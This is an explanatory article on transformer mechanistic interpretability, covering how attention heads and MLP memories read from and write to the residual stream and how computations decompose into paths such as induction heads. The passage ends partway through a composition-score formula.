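# Tracing computational paths through a transformer's residual stream, attention and MLP layers

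## How attention heads and MLP layers share the residual stream

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current language models, including the ones that run ChatGPT and Claude. It takes text as input and scores every possible next piece of text. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to explain how the numbers inside such a network produce its output. One of the field's methods is tracing computational paths. A researcher picks a behaviour, such as completing "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", and follows the information from the input words through the network's internal parts to the answer.

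A transformer's layers are built from attention heads and MLP layers. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a much older and simpler network used here as a building block.) They all read from and add to one shared set of vectors, the residual stream, which makes it possible to trace computational paths through the model. Because of this sharing, the weights of a single head or MLP layer are often not enough to determine what it does.

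### From tokens to logits

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older open models common in this research, each have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of blocks, also called layers. Each block contains several attention heads and one MLP layer. After the last block, the model multiplies the vector at each position by an unembedding matrix, $W_U$, to get a raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to sum to one.

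Let $x$ stand for the vectors at all positions before a block, and $x'$ for the vectors after it. Leaving normalisation aside for the moment, the block computes

$$x' = x + \text{attention}(x) + \text{MLP}(x + \text{attention}(x)).$$

Neither half of the block overwrites $x$. Each computes something from the current vectors and adds the result. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, unroll this rule over all $L$ blocks:

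$$x^{L} = x^{0} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left(a^{\ell} + m^{\ell}\right),$$

where $x^0$ is the embedding, $a^\ell$ the attention output of block $\ell$ and $m^\ell$ its MLP output. The 48-block version of GPT-2 therefore ends with a sum of 97 vectors at each position: one embedding, 48 attention outputs and 48 MLP outputs.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) introduced the name "residual stream" for this running sum and describes it as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. In the paper's terms, which the field has adopted, a component (an attention head or an MLP layer) "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the stream by a weight matrix and "writes" to it when it adds its output.

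Multiplying a sum by $W_U$ is the same as multiplying each term by $W_U$ and adding the results, so every component has an identifiable share of each logit. This decomposition is exact, up to a final rescaling. However, a component's share may differ from the effect of deleting it, because each $a^\ell$ and $m^\ell$ is a nonlinear function of all the earlier terms in the sum, so deleting one term also changes the later ones.

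An MLP layer typically has four times as many hidden units as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that by block 25 of a 50-block model, the units that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about 100 to 1. The outputs of different components must therefore overlap. A component's output stays in the stream until another component removes it. They saw hints that some heads and MLP units do this by reading a direction and writing its negative, so a vector that block 5 adds may be partly gone by block 20.

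### What an attention head does

An attention head moves information from some positions to others. At each position $i$ it computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, and for every position $j$ up to and including $i$ it computes a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V x_j$. The score for each $j$ is the dot product of $q_i$ and $k_j$, divided by the square root of the head's dimension. A softmax over $j$ turns the scores into attention weights $A_{ij}$, which are never negative and sum to one. The head then averages the values with these weights, multiplies the average by the weight matrix $W_O$ and adds the result to the stream at position $i$.

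In this standard description the four matrices look like four separate things. They always act in pairs, however, so Elhage and colleagues multiply them together:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \frac{x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$$

$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

The first line is the QK circuit, which decides which positions the head attends to. The second contains the OV circuit, which decides what the head copies from an attended position and how it writes it. Consider a head whose QK circuit gives the highest score to the position just before the current one, and whose OV circuit copies the identity of the token there. Its effect is to add to each position a record of which token came before. (Many models rotate the queries and keys by an amount that depends on position, so the score depends on the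 distance between $i$ and $j$ too. The division of labour stays the same.)

The softmax is the only nonlinear step in an attention head. If a researcher freezes the attention weights at their values on a given prompt, the head's output becomes a linear function of the stream. But the stream enters a head in three places, as query, key and value, and an earlier component that alters the query or the key changes where the head attends.

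Heads in the same block run in parallel, and the block adds their outputs to the residual stream. A head often has 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream has hundreds to tens of thousands. Two heads can therefore work in separate subspaces of the stream and barely affect each other.

Attention is the only operation in which one position's vector affects another's. In the prompt about Beats Music, the vector at "by" starts out as just the embedding of "by", so any information about the company has to arrive through an attention head. An MLP layer can add facts about Beats Music at the position of "Music", but those facts reach the end of the prompt only if a head in a later block carries them there. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) therefore call attention outputs "global" updates and MLP outputs "local"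 ones.

### The MLP layer as keys, coefficients and values

An MLP layer applies the same function to each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function $f$ to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote this out one hidden unit at a time:

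$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i + b.$$

"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" treats each hidden unit in an MLP layer as a "memory" with two vectors, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The key is a row of the first weight matrix, and the value is a row of the second. The layer takes the dot product of its input $x$ with the key, then writes the value in proportion to the coefficient $f(x \cdot k_i)$. If $f$ is ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, a memory writes nothing when $x \cdot k_i$ is zero or negative. The model in the paper had 16 blocks with 4,096 memories each, 65,536 in total, and human annotators found recognisable text patterns behind the sampled keys.

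The words "key" and "value" have different meanings in attention heads and MLP layers. An attention head computes its keys and values from each prompt. In an MLP layer, they are weights that stay the same for every prompt, and only the coefficients on the memories vary. Attention weights must sum to one, but these coefficients are not normalised, and hundreds of memories can be active together. The input $x$ is the residual stream at that position, which is no longer just the token's embedding.

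Most current open models use a gated version. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, list Llama, OLMo, Qwen and Mistral as users of the variant named SwiGLU, and Gemma as a user of a close relative. A gated memory has two reading vectors in place of one key:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate},i} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in},i} \cdot x)\; w_{\text{out},i}.$$

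Swish is a smoothed ReLU that dips slightly below zero for small negative inputs. Suppose the gate product is 2 and the other product is −1.5. Swish(2) is about 1.76, so the coefficient is about −2.6, and the layer subtracts the value vector. This could never happen with ReLU. A gated memory can therefore promote a direction on one prompt and suppress it on another. Gerstner and Schütze also point out that flipping the signs of both $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ leaves the computation unchanged. The sign of a value vector therefore has no meaning on its own, and you can't tell from the output weights alone whether a memory promotes or suppresses a direction.

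*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) uses "key" for the matrix inside Swish and "gate" for the other one, the reverse of Gerstner and Schütze's usage.

Many of the largest models split the MLP layer into many "experts", each a small MLP, and a router picks a few for each token. The sum over memories then includes only those in the chosen experts. In most of these layers, the router reads the residual stream, so earlier components influence which memories are available.

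### Normalisation before each read

The equations so far leave out one operation. Before a component reads the stream, most current models normalise a copy of it. *First Attentions Last* (2025) gives the full block as

$$x' = x + \text{attention}(\text{LN}(x)) + \text{MLP}\big(\text{LN}(x + \text{attention}(\text{LN}(x)))\big).$$

Layer normalisation (LN) subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Many recent models instead use RMSNorm, which does not subtract the mean and divides by the root mean square of the entries.

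Elhage and colleagues show that researchers can fold every part of the normalisation except the division into the neighbouring weight matrices. The divisor depends on the whole vector, so a component can weaken the match between the stream and a memory's key without changing the stream in the key's direction. Suppose a model uses RMSNorm, the stream is (3, 4, 0, 0) and a memory has the key (1, 0, 0, 0). The root mean square is 2.5, so the key's dot product with the normalised stream is 3 / 2.5 = 1.2. If another component then adds (0, 0, 12, 0), which has no overlap with the key, the root mean square rises to 6.5 and the product falls by more than half, to about 0.46.

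In a real model with thousands of dimensions, a single component seldom changes the length of the stream that much, and researchers usually freeze the divisor at its value on the given prompt. All the terms going into one read then share one scaling factor, so their relative sizes stay comparable. Comparisons between reads in different blocks are less reliable because the factors differ. The stream also tends to grow with depth as layers add their outputs, so any one layer's share of it shrinks. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) discusses this effect as "dilution".

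### Sequential blocks, parallel blocks and newer designs

In the block above, attention goes first, and the MLP layer reads a stream that already contains the attention output. This is the sequential design, and GPT-2 has it. GPT-J runs the two side by side:

$$x' = x + \text{attention}(\text{LN}(x)) + \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(x)).$$

In GPT-J, the attention and MLP layers of a block read the same normalised copy of the residual stream, as *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) describes, so the MLP layer does not receive the attention output of its own block. If a head in block 10 adds a company's name to the residual stream, the MLP layer of block 10 can use it in GPT-2, but in GPT-J the first MLP layer that can is in block 11. A diagram of the possible paths through one model is therefore wrong for the other, even though both models can be written as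 the same kind of sum.

Some models of 2026 have given up the plain sum. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a stream made of several parallel copies, with the update

$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l\, F_l(A_l X_l).$$

Here $F_l$ is the attention or MLP computation, $A_l$ blends the copies into one input for it, $C_l$ distributes its output over the copies, and $B_l$ mixes the copies with one another. *Motif 3* (2026) uses a modified form with four streams. Unrolling the equation still gives one term per component, but a product of mixing matrices now multiplies each term, and the model computes those matrices partly from the prompt. Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from Kimi (2026), instead uses "Attention Residuals", in which each component receives a learned, weighted mixture of earlier outputs rather than the equally weighted sum in an ordinary stream.

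Researchers developed tracing methods for residual streams that are a plain sum of layer outputs. Designs with mixing weights complicate these methods but don't obviously make them unusable, because a researcher can freeze the mixing weights on a given prompt, much as one freezes attention weights. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) has begun to adapt causal interventions to models with several streams.

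### Circuits and paths

Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computational graph that contributes to a particular behaviour. Its nodes are components, or smaller units inside them, and its edges are the flow of information between them. (The QK and OV circuits are an older, narrower use of the word, for two parts of a single head.) A path is a single chain within the graph, from an input token to an output, in which each component reads what the previous one wrote. The shortest path has no components, where the embedding goes straight through the stream to the unembedding. A longer path may pass through an MLP layer at one position, a head that carries the result to another position, and a further MLP layer there. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can write a transformer's computation in terms of such paths.

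A researcher can inspect the weights of a single MLP memory in a middle block, but its coefficient on a given prompt depends on what earlier heads and MLP layers have written at that position and on the length of the residual stream vector there. The effect of its value vector depends on which later components read that direction. The ends of the model are simpler, because attention in the first block reads only embeddings and the last MLP layer's output affects only the logits. In between, even a head with an obvious attention pattern can be misinterpreted. Elhage and colleagues found heads that simply attend to the previous token, and they warn that anyone who overlooks how a later head uses that output would misjudge the first head's purpose.

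## Why an MLP layer's memories depend on what earlier components wrote

An MLP memory's coefficient depends on the contents of the residual stream, so to explain why the memory was active on a given prompt, a researcher has to find which earlier components wrote the matching content.

### The terms inside a coefficient

Take a memory with key $k$ in block $\ell$ of a sequential model that uses ReLU. Freeze the normalisation divisor and fold it into $k$. The input to the layer is a sum, so the dot product with the key splits into one term for each earlier component:

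$$c = \text{ReLU}\Big(k \cdot e + \sum_{h} k \cdot h + \sum_{\ell' < \ell} k \cdot m^{\ell'} + b\Big).$$

Here $e$ is the embedding at the memory's own position, $h$ runs over the outputs of all heads up to and including block $\ell$, $m^{\ell'}$ is the output of an earlier MLP layer, and $b$ is the memory's bias. (In a parallel model such as GPT-J, the heads of block $\ell$ itself drop out.)

Apart from the scaling, the embedding term $k \cdot e$ depends only on the current token, so you could compute it for the whole vocabulary without running the model on any text.

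The head terms bring in the rest of the prompt. Written out position by position, a head's term is

$$k \cdot h = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\; k^{\top} W_{OV}\, x_j.$$

Each position $j$ contributes its attention weight times the match between the memory's key and what the head copies from $j$. The memory can be inactive because what the head copied doesn't match the key, or because the head attended to the wrong positions.

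An earlier MLP layer's output is a weighted sum of values, so its term is a sum of products $c'\,(k \cdot v')$, plus a constant if that layer has an output bias. The number $k \cdot v'$ is fixed by the weights and is a simple case of what researchers call virtual weights. The number $c'$ is another memory's coefficient, and its own expansion contains further heads and memories. The later memory's own bias is the only term that never varies, and it acts as a threshold when it is negative.

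### Two heads and one threshold

Suppose that on some prompt the embedding adds 0.2, head A adds 0.9, head B adds 0.8, and the bias is −1.5. The sum is 0.4, so the coefficient is 0.4.

If we remove head A, the sum becomes 0.2 + 0.8 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the coefficient is 0. If we remove head B instead, the sum is −0.4, and the coefficient is again 0. Each removal lowers the coefficient by the full 0.4, so the two effects add up to 0.8, twice the original coefficient.

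One might hope that a better accounting rule would settle the matter. Several reasonable rules exist, and they disagree:

| Rule | Embedding | Head A | Head B | Bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing it | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | – | 1.0 |
| Its term inside the ReLU | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −1.5 | 0.4 |
| Effect of adding it, in the order embedding, A, B | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | – | 0.4 |
| Effect of adding it, in the order embedding, B, A | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |
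| Average of those two orders | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | – | 0.4 |

No rule for dividing the coefficient between A and B can fix this problem, because it comes from the function itself. If the coefficient were A's part plus B's part plus a constant, then the coefficient with both heads present plus the coefficient with neither would equal the coefficient with A alone plus the coefficient with B alone. In the example, the first sum is 0.4 + 0 and the second is 0 + 0. The 0.4 belongs to the pair, because this memory activates only when A and B are both present.

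With a bias of 0, head A's share is 0.9 under every rule in the table. The coefficient is 1.9 with both heads, 1.1 with A alone, 1.0 with B alone and 0.2 with neither, so adding A raises it by 0.9 whether or not B is present. Whether unique shares exist therefore depends on how far the sum is above the threshold on that prompt.

Gated memories have the same difficulty even without a bias, because they multiply two reads of the stream. Suppose head A alone supplies the gate product, 2, and head B alone supplies the other product, 1.5. The coefficient is Swish(2) × 1.5, about 2.64, and removing either head makes it 0. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) handles this case with a "half rule". Swish(z) is z times a sigmoid, a number between 0 and 1. The rule freezes the sigmoid at its value on the prompt, which leaves a plain product of two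 reads, and then halves the credit passed back through each read. Heads A and B get 1.32 each, which adds up to the full coefficient. The equal split is a sensible convention, but the model's computation doesn't require it.

### What people saw in the keys

The key-value picture rests on experiments that Geva and colleagues published in 2020. They used a 16-block model with 247 million parameters, very small by present standards, trained on Wikipedia text. The researchers sampled 160 keys, ten from each block. For each key, they computed the coefficient on every prefix of every sentence in the training set ("I", "I love", "I love dogs") and kept the 25 prefixes with the highest values. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25.

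Every key had at least one identifiable pattern, and the average was 3.6. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes fitted at least one pattern. One key in block 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes". A key in block 6 responded to military texts ending in "base" or "bases", and one in block 16 responded to passages about television shows. Up to block 9, most patterns were shallow, often just a shared last word. From block 10 on, most concerned topic or meaning.

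The block-16 key responds to television, and one of its trigger texts is "From the original NBC daytime version, archived". The MLP layer receives only the vector at the position of "archived", a word that has nothing to do with television, so some head in that block or an earlier one must have carried information there from "NBC" or "daytime". Geva and colleagues computed each coefficient from the vector at the key's own block, after attention. The trigger texts therefore reflect all the computation between the words and the key, which follows one path or, more likely, many. If you kept the key and changed the heads below it, the list of texts would change.

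In *MemoryLLM* (2026), a study from Apple, Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues raise the same objection. They argue that a key in a middle block matches a mixture that depends on context, and that there is no straightforward way to map it back onto the original tokens. The 2020 study mentions in a footnote that the residual carries information from earlier self-attention layers. It also reports that values in the lower blocks made little sense when read as next-word predictions. It suggests that the cause might be "the interplay between feed-forward layers and self-attention layers", but leaves the question for later work. (Feed-forward layer, or FFN, is another name for an MLP layer.)

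### How memories combine

Geva and colleagues also studied what the values do. They multiplied each value vector by the unembedding matrix and treated the top-scoring word as the memory's own prediction. They did the same for whole layers and for the residual stream. This method relies on what they call a naive assumption, that all blocks write in the same space as the last one.

On 4,000 passages that the model had not trained on, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 memories, or roughly 400 to 2,000 at once. In every layer, the top word of the layer's output differed from the top word of every single memory in at least about 68% of cases. For example, if one memory scores Paris 3, London 2 and Rome 0, and another scores Paris 0, London 2 and Rome 3, London comes first in their sum, with 4 points against 3 each for Paris and Rome, even though it comes first in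 neither memory. This can easily happen when a thousand memories are active. Taking the most active memory's top word as the layer's contribution will therefore usually be wrong.

The residual stream keeps most of its content from one layer to the next. In about a third of cases, the model's final prediction was already the stream's top word in the bottom few blocks, and this share grew quickly from block 10. An MLP layer's own top word was usually different from the stream's, but in the vast majority of cases the layer left the stream's top word unchanged.

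When the top word did change, it rarely changed to the MLP layer's top choice. More often, the new word was one that neither the stream nor the layer had ranked first, which Geva and colleagues call a "compromise" prediction. The London example also applies here, with the stream and the layer in place of the two memories. Of 100 such changes the researchers examined in the last block, 66 produced a word semantically distant from the old one ("people" became "same"), and 34 produced a related word ("later" became "earlier"). They conjecture that MLP layers sometimes act as a veto, demoting the leading candidate so that another word ranks first.

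These comparisons use the stream just before and just after an MLP layer. The stream before the layer already contains the same block's attention output, so the comparisons treat the heads' changes as part of the layer's input. The experiment therefore shows how MLP layers adjust a prediction, but not how much the heads contributed to it.

### Heads that switch on particular memories

The most direct way to see this dependence is to pick a memory and look at the head terms in its expansion. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, did this for "next-token neurons" in GPT-2 Large. A neuron, the usual word for a memory in this literature, is a next-token neuron if its value vector lines up closely with the embedding of a single token, so that it promotes that token when active. They took 40 of these neurons from each of the last five blocks, ran 10,000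 prompts and kept the 20 prompts that activated each neuron most. On each prompt they scored every head by the dot product of its output with the neuron's key, the term $k \cdot h$. They counted a head as active if its score was two standard deviations above the mean.

Some heads contributed to a neuron only for certain uses of a word. One head contributed to the neuron for "as" on "will be available as early as" and "would reach as high as" but not on "other kinds of work, such as". The neuron for "number" had one head for rankings ("peaked at number one") and another for identifiers ("passport number"). A list of the neuron's top texts would mix the two uses, but the head terms separate them because the same memory is active for different reasons on different prompts.

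It is harder to say how general this is. The researchers had GPT-4 write a description of when each head was active and then use it to classify new prompts. The average score for GPT-2 Large was 0.575, slightly better than the 0.5 or so expected from guessing. GPT-4 may be responsible for part of the shortfall, because it failed to describe heads that respond to repeated phrases.

To check for a causal effect, Neo and colleagues set individual heads to zero. In all three sizes of GPT-2 they tested, the probability of the neuron's token fell significantly more on prompts where the head was active than on other prompts. The drops were small, possibly because similar heads do the same job or backup heads take over when one fails. Removal may therefore understate a head's share here, whereas it exaggerated each head's share in the two-head example. Zeroing a head also removes its output from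 the input to every later component, so the test does not isolate the link from that head to the neuron.

Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, ranked all the earlier layers at once. They tested GPT-2 Large and Llama-7B on questions whose answers are languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months. They found the 100 MLP neurons that most raised the probability of the right answer, then took the dot product of each neuron's key with everything earlier components had written at that position.

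Attention layers in the middle-to-deep part of the model activated many of the late neurons, but the mix of sources varied with the subject. For capitals in GPT-2 Large, the four highest-ranked sources were all attention layers. For numbers, the top three were MLP layers. Some of the attention layers that activated late neurons also contributed to the answer directly. Those attention layers depended on MLP neurons from the shallow and middle blocks. When the researchers disabled the 1,000 most important of these neurons for each sentence, the probability of the correct answer fell by about 95% in both models. Disabling 1,000 random neurons lowered it by about 1%. Random neurons are a weak comparison because most neurons matter little on any one prompt, but a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. The path runs from early memories through attention heads to late memories, as it also does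 in studies of factual recall.

The pattern also holds for whole components. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) scored the link from a component to a later MLP layer by multiplying the component's output by the layer's whole matrix of keys and taking the length of the result. They subtracted one component's output from the inputs of the later MLP layers only, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, the rank correlation between the scores and the drop in performance was 0.90 among components of the same block, where 1 would be a perfect ordering.

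In any sum of contributions, one of the largest terms can explain nothing about why the model answers one prompt differently from another. In an experiment that traced credit backwards from a model's answer, components in the first block behaved like bias terms. They got a lot of credit on every prompt, whether or not the prompt contained the task under study.

### Gated memories in newer models

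GPT-2 and Pythia have plain MLP layers. The most detailed study of gated layers is by Arora and colleagues, who traced links from neuron to neuron in Llama 3.1 8B. In one task, the model had to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The parents … are". When the researchers held all but about 200 neurons at their average values, the model kept nearly all of its preference for the right verb.

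To measure the links, they started from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons and computed how much each one contributes to each later one, with the sigmoids, attention weights and normalisation frozen. One version counted only direct contributions, and the other also counted contributions that pass through neurons in between. The direct version gave better circuits, with about 100,000 links preserving over 80% of the model's preference. This is strong evidence that a gated memory's coefficient depends on identifiable earlier memories, and that the dependence is spread over many of them. Heads do not appear as nodes in these graphs because, with attention weights frozen, a head that carries a signal from one neuron to another is counted as part of the link between them.

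In a second task, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers identified two neurons, in blocks 6 and 21, that they label "Texas", and three in blocks 30 and 31 that promote "Austin". When they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, the model named the capital of a different state. This result is consistent with the late neurons depending on the earlier ones, but the researchers measured the model's answer, not the late neurons' coefficients.

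Yang (2026), in *More Than Memory*, tested whole MLP layers in four models, two of them from the gated Qwen family. Each model had to find a fact in a text of about 8,000 tokens. In the literal version, the question used the same words as the passage with the answer, and in the semantic version it shared few of them. Yang scaled each layer's output separately by a factor from 0 to 2. Removing some layers made the answer worse, and doubling their output made it better. Other layers had the opposite effect, and for a third group both changes made the answer worse. Sixty percent of layers changed groups between the literal and semantic versions.

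The weights were identical in both versions, so we can't infer the layer's role from the weights alone. But Yang's test doesn't show where the change arose. The memories may have had different coefficients, or later components may have used similar outputs differently.

### When the weights or the trigger texts are enough

Analyzing a single memory can still be useful. Suppose a memory's embedding term is 3.0 for the token "substitutes", its bias is −1.0, and all the heads and earlier MLP layers together never move the sum by more than 0.5. The coefficient on that token then stays between 1.5 and 2.5, whatever the context. "Responds to *substitutes*" fully describes when the memory fires, and one could get that description from the weights.

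Memories close to this ideal seem to exist, mainly in the lower blocks. Geva and colleagues deleted either the first or the last token from a key's trigger texts. Deleting the last token changed the coefficient more, though less so in the upper blocks. In the minority of cases where at least one memory made the same prediction as its layer, 60% of the predicted words were common words such as "the" or "of", and 43% of the inputs had fewer than five tokens. The researchers suggest that the model may keep very common patterns "cached" in individual memories, so it doesn't need to combine memories for those patterns. Gerstner and Schütze also cite neurons that detect a particular token and suppress its repetition.

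Jaiswal and colleagues took the idea to its limit by building models in which every MLP layer reads only the token's embedding. All the head and MLP terms drop out of the expansion, and each layer becomes a lookup table with one entry per token in the vocabulary. The change raised perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token (lower is better). With 737 million parameters each, the altered model scored 22.1 on web text and a normal one scored 19.7. Letting part of each MLP layer read the stream again closed most of the gap in larger models.

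A normal model with 265 million parameters scored 23.2, worse than the altered one. So memories that depend only on the current token are useful, though less useful than memories that also depend on context. The comparison used models trained from scratch, and it doesn't measure what fraction of the memories in an ordinary model are independent of context.

Even when a memory depends on context, its weights show which directions activate it. Gerstner and Schütze compare each gated neuron's reading vectors with its output vector in 12 models. A neuron strengthens the direction it reads if its output vector points the same way, and removes that direction if its output vector points the opposite way. Strengthening neurons are common in early and middle blocks, while later blocks lean towards neurons that remove what they read. They also find many neurons that "double-check" a concept, using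 two reading vectors that are nearly at right angles but seem to stand for the same thing. Because this analysis uses only the weights, it shows only what a neuron does if a direction is present.

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduces ROTATE, the strongest recent case for interpreting neurons from their weights. Most neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, and ROTATE looks for these concepts without running the model on text. It starts from a neuron's weight vector and searches for nearby directions that give very high or low scores to a few vocabulary tokens and scores near zero to the rest, a sign that each represents a single concept. Each time it finds such a direction, it masks the tokens involved and searches again.

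To test the directions, the researchers had a language model write a description of each, then 40 texts that fit the description and 40 that did not. A direction passed if the fitting texts activated the neuron significantly more. In Llama 3.1 8B, 71% of the directions passed in one block and 58% in another. In Gemma 2 2B, just under half passed. About a fifth would have passed by chance in each model. Descriptions of whole neurons built this way beat descriptions based on top-activating texts by two or three to one.

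Those are good results for a method that ignores attention heads, but the descriptions were not based purely on weights. The language model that wrote them was also given the texts that matched each direction most strongly, and those matches were measured in the stream after attention had acted on it. The researchers also chose favourable blocks, where the weights line up well with the vocabulary. ROTATE recovers the things a key can match. For a particular prompt, someone still has to find out which of them was in the stream and which head or earlier memory put it there.

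## Writing a transformer as a sum of paths

Expanding a memory's coefficient lists the heads and earlier memories that wrote the matching content, but it doesn't trace their inputs. Elhage and colleagues showed how to continue the expansion back to the tokens and forward to the logits, so that every term belongs to one complete path. They derived it for attention-only models, leaving out biases and normalisation.

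### One attention layer

The simplest case is a model with no layers. Its logits are $W_U e_i$, where $e_i$ is the embedding of the current token. At best, such a model can learn which tokens tend to follow which, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

Now add one layer of heads. The stream at position $i$ becomes the embedding plus whatever each head copies there, and multiplying by $W_U$ gives

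$$\text{logits}_i = W_U e_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\; W_U W_{OV}^h\, e_j.$$

The first term is the direct path from the embedding to the logits. Each head adds one path, so a layer of 12 heads gives 13 paths. With the attention weights $A^h_{ij}$ frozen, the logits are a linear function of the embeddings.

You can multiply the matrices along a single-head path into a table with one row and one column per token in the vocabulary. Each entry shows how much attending to one token changes the score of another. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table has 2.5 billion entries. In the 12-head model that Elhage and colleagues examined, 10 heads mostly raised the score of the attended token itself, meaning they copied it.

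The same tables explain some odd mistakes. The current token affects where a head attends, but the head's effect on the logits then depends only on the attended token. If a head promotes "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

### Two attention layers

With attention frozen, each head is a linear map from the vectors at all positions to a new set of vectors. Write $H_a$ for the map of a first-layer head, $H_b$ for that of a second-layer head, and $e$ for all the embeddings together. Each layer keeps the stream and adds its heads' outputs to it:

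$$\text{logits} = W_U \Big(1 + \sum_b H_b\Big)\Big(1 + \sum_a H_a\Big)\, e.$$

Multiplying out the brackets turns this product of layers into a sum of paths:

$$\text{logits} = W_U e + \sum_a W_U H_a e + \sum_b W_U H_b e + \sum_b \sum_a W_U H_b H_a e.$$

A model with two layers of 12 heads each has 1 direct path, 24 single-head paths and 12 × 12 = 144 two-head paths, or 169 in total.

A two-head path behaves like a single head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. Its OV matrix is the product of the two heads' OV matrices, and its attention pattern is the product of their attention patterns. Suppose the second head attends from position 5 to position 3 with a weight of 0.8, and the first head attends from position 3 to position 1 with a weight of 0.5. The route through position 3 then carries information from position 1 to position 5 with a weight of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.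 If both heads attend to the previous token, together they move information two tokens forward.

### Q-, K- and V-composition

Two components compose when the later one uses the earlier one's output. In the 144 two-head paths, the second head copies what the first one wrote, so the first head's output enters through the second head's value (V-composition). It can also enter through the second head's query (Q-composition) or key (K-composition), where it changes which positions the second head attends to. Q- and K-composition don't appear as separate terms in the sum above because they affect only the attention weights, which the sum treats as given.

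To see them, we have to expand the attention score too. After the first layer, the stream at each position is the embedding plus 12 head outputs. Writing $a_i$ for what head $a$ wrote at position $i$, the score of a second-layer head is

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} \Big(e_i + \sum_a a_i\Big)^{\top} W_{QK} \Big(e_j + \sum_a a_j\Big).$$

The attention score of each second-layer head also has 13 × 13 = 169 terms, which are summed before the softmax. One term compares the two tokens directly, 12 involve only Q-composition, 12 involve only K-composition, and 144 involve both.

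The best-known use of K-composition is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has already occurred in the text. Taylor (2024), in *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability*, uses the example "The quick brown fox … the quick brown", where the next word should be "fox". Two heads do the work:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head copies the identity of each token to the position after it. The stream at "fox" now also contains a record of "brown".
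2. In the second layer, at the final "brown", the induction head's query looks for positions with a record of "brown". The key at "fox" matches.
3. The induction head's OV circuit copies "fox" to the final position and raises its logit.

The induction head attends strongly from the second "brown" to "fox". Nothing in the embedding of "fox" matches "brown", so explaining this pattern requires knowing what the previous-token head wrote at "fox". The main term in the sum for the logits is a single-head path from "fox" through the induction head to the output. The previous-token head contributes to this term only through the attention weight, so a list of the largest logit paths would omit it.

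Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, watched this structure form during training. They trained models to predict random sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before. In a simplified attention-only version with one head per layer, the second head's score had four adjustable content terms. One compared the two tokens directly, and the others used Q-composition, K-composition or both. Of these, only the K-composition term grew, along with the first head's preference for the previous position.

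Tracing a full two-layer transformer with MLP layers, trained on the same task, showed that it had also learned an induction head. Its query, key and value ran mostly through the first MLP layer, though an induction head doesn't need that layer. Researchers therefore can't tell which route a particular model uses just by knowing the simplest circuit for a behaviour.

The weights of large models are much harder to analyse in this way. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines an induction head by its behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where ordinary word statistics don't help predict the next token. The paper reports such heads in models of every size studied, except those with only one layer.

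### Measuring composition and path length

Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can multiply one component's output weights by a later component's input weights to get the virtual weights between them. Elhage and colleagues summarise the virtual weights between two heads in a composition score. For K-composition between a first-layer head $a$ and a second-layer head $b$, it is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{b}\, W_{OV}^{a} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{b} \rVert_F\; \lVert W_{OV}^{a} \rVert_F},$$

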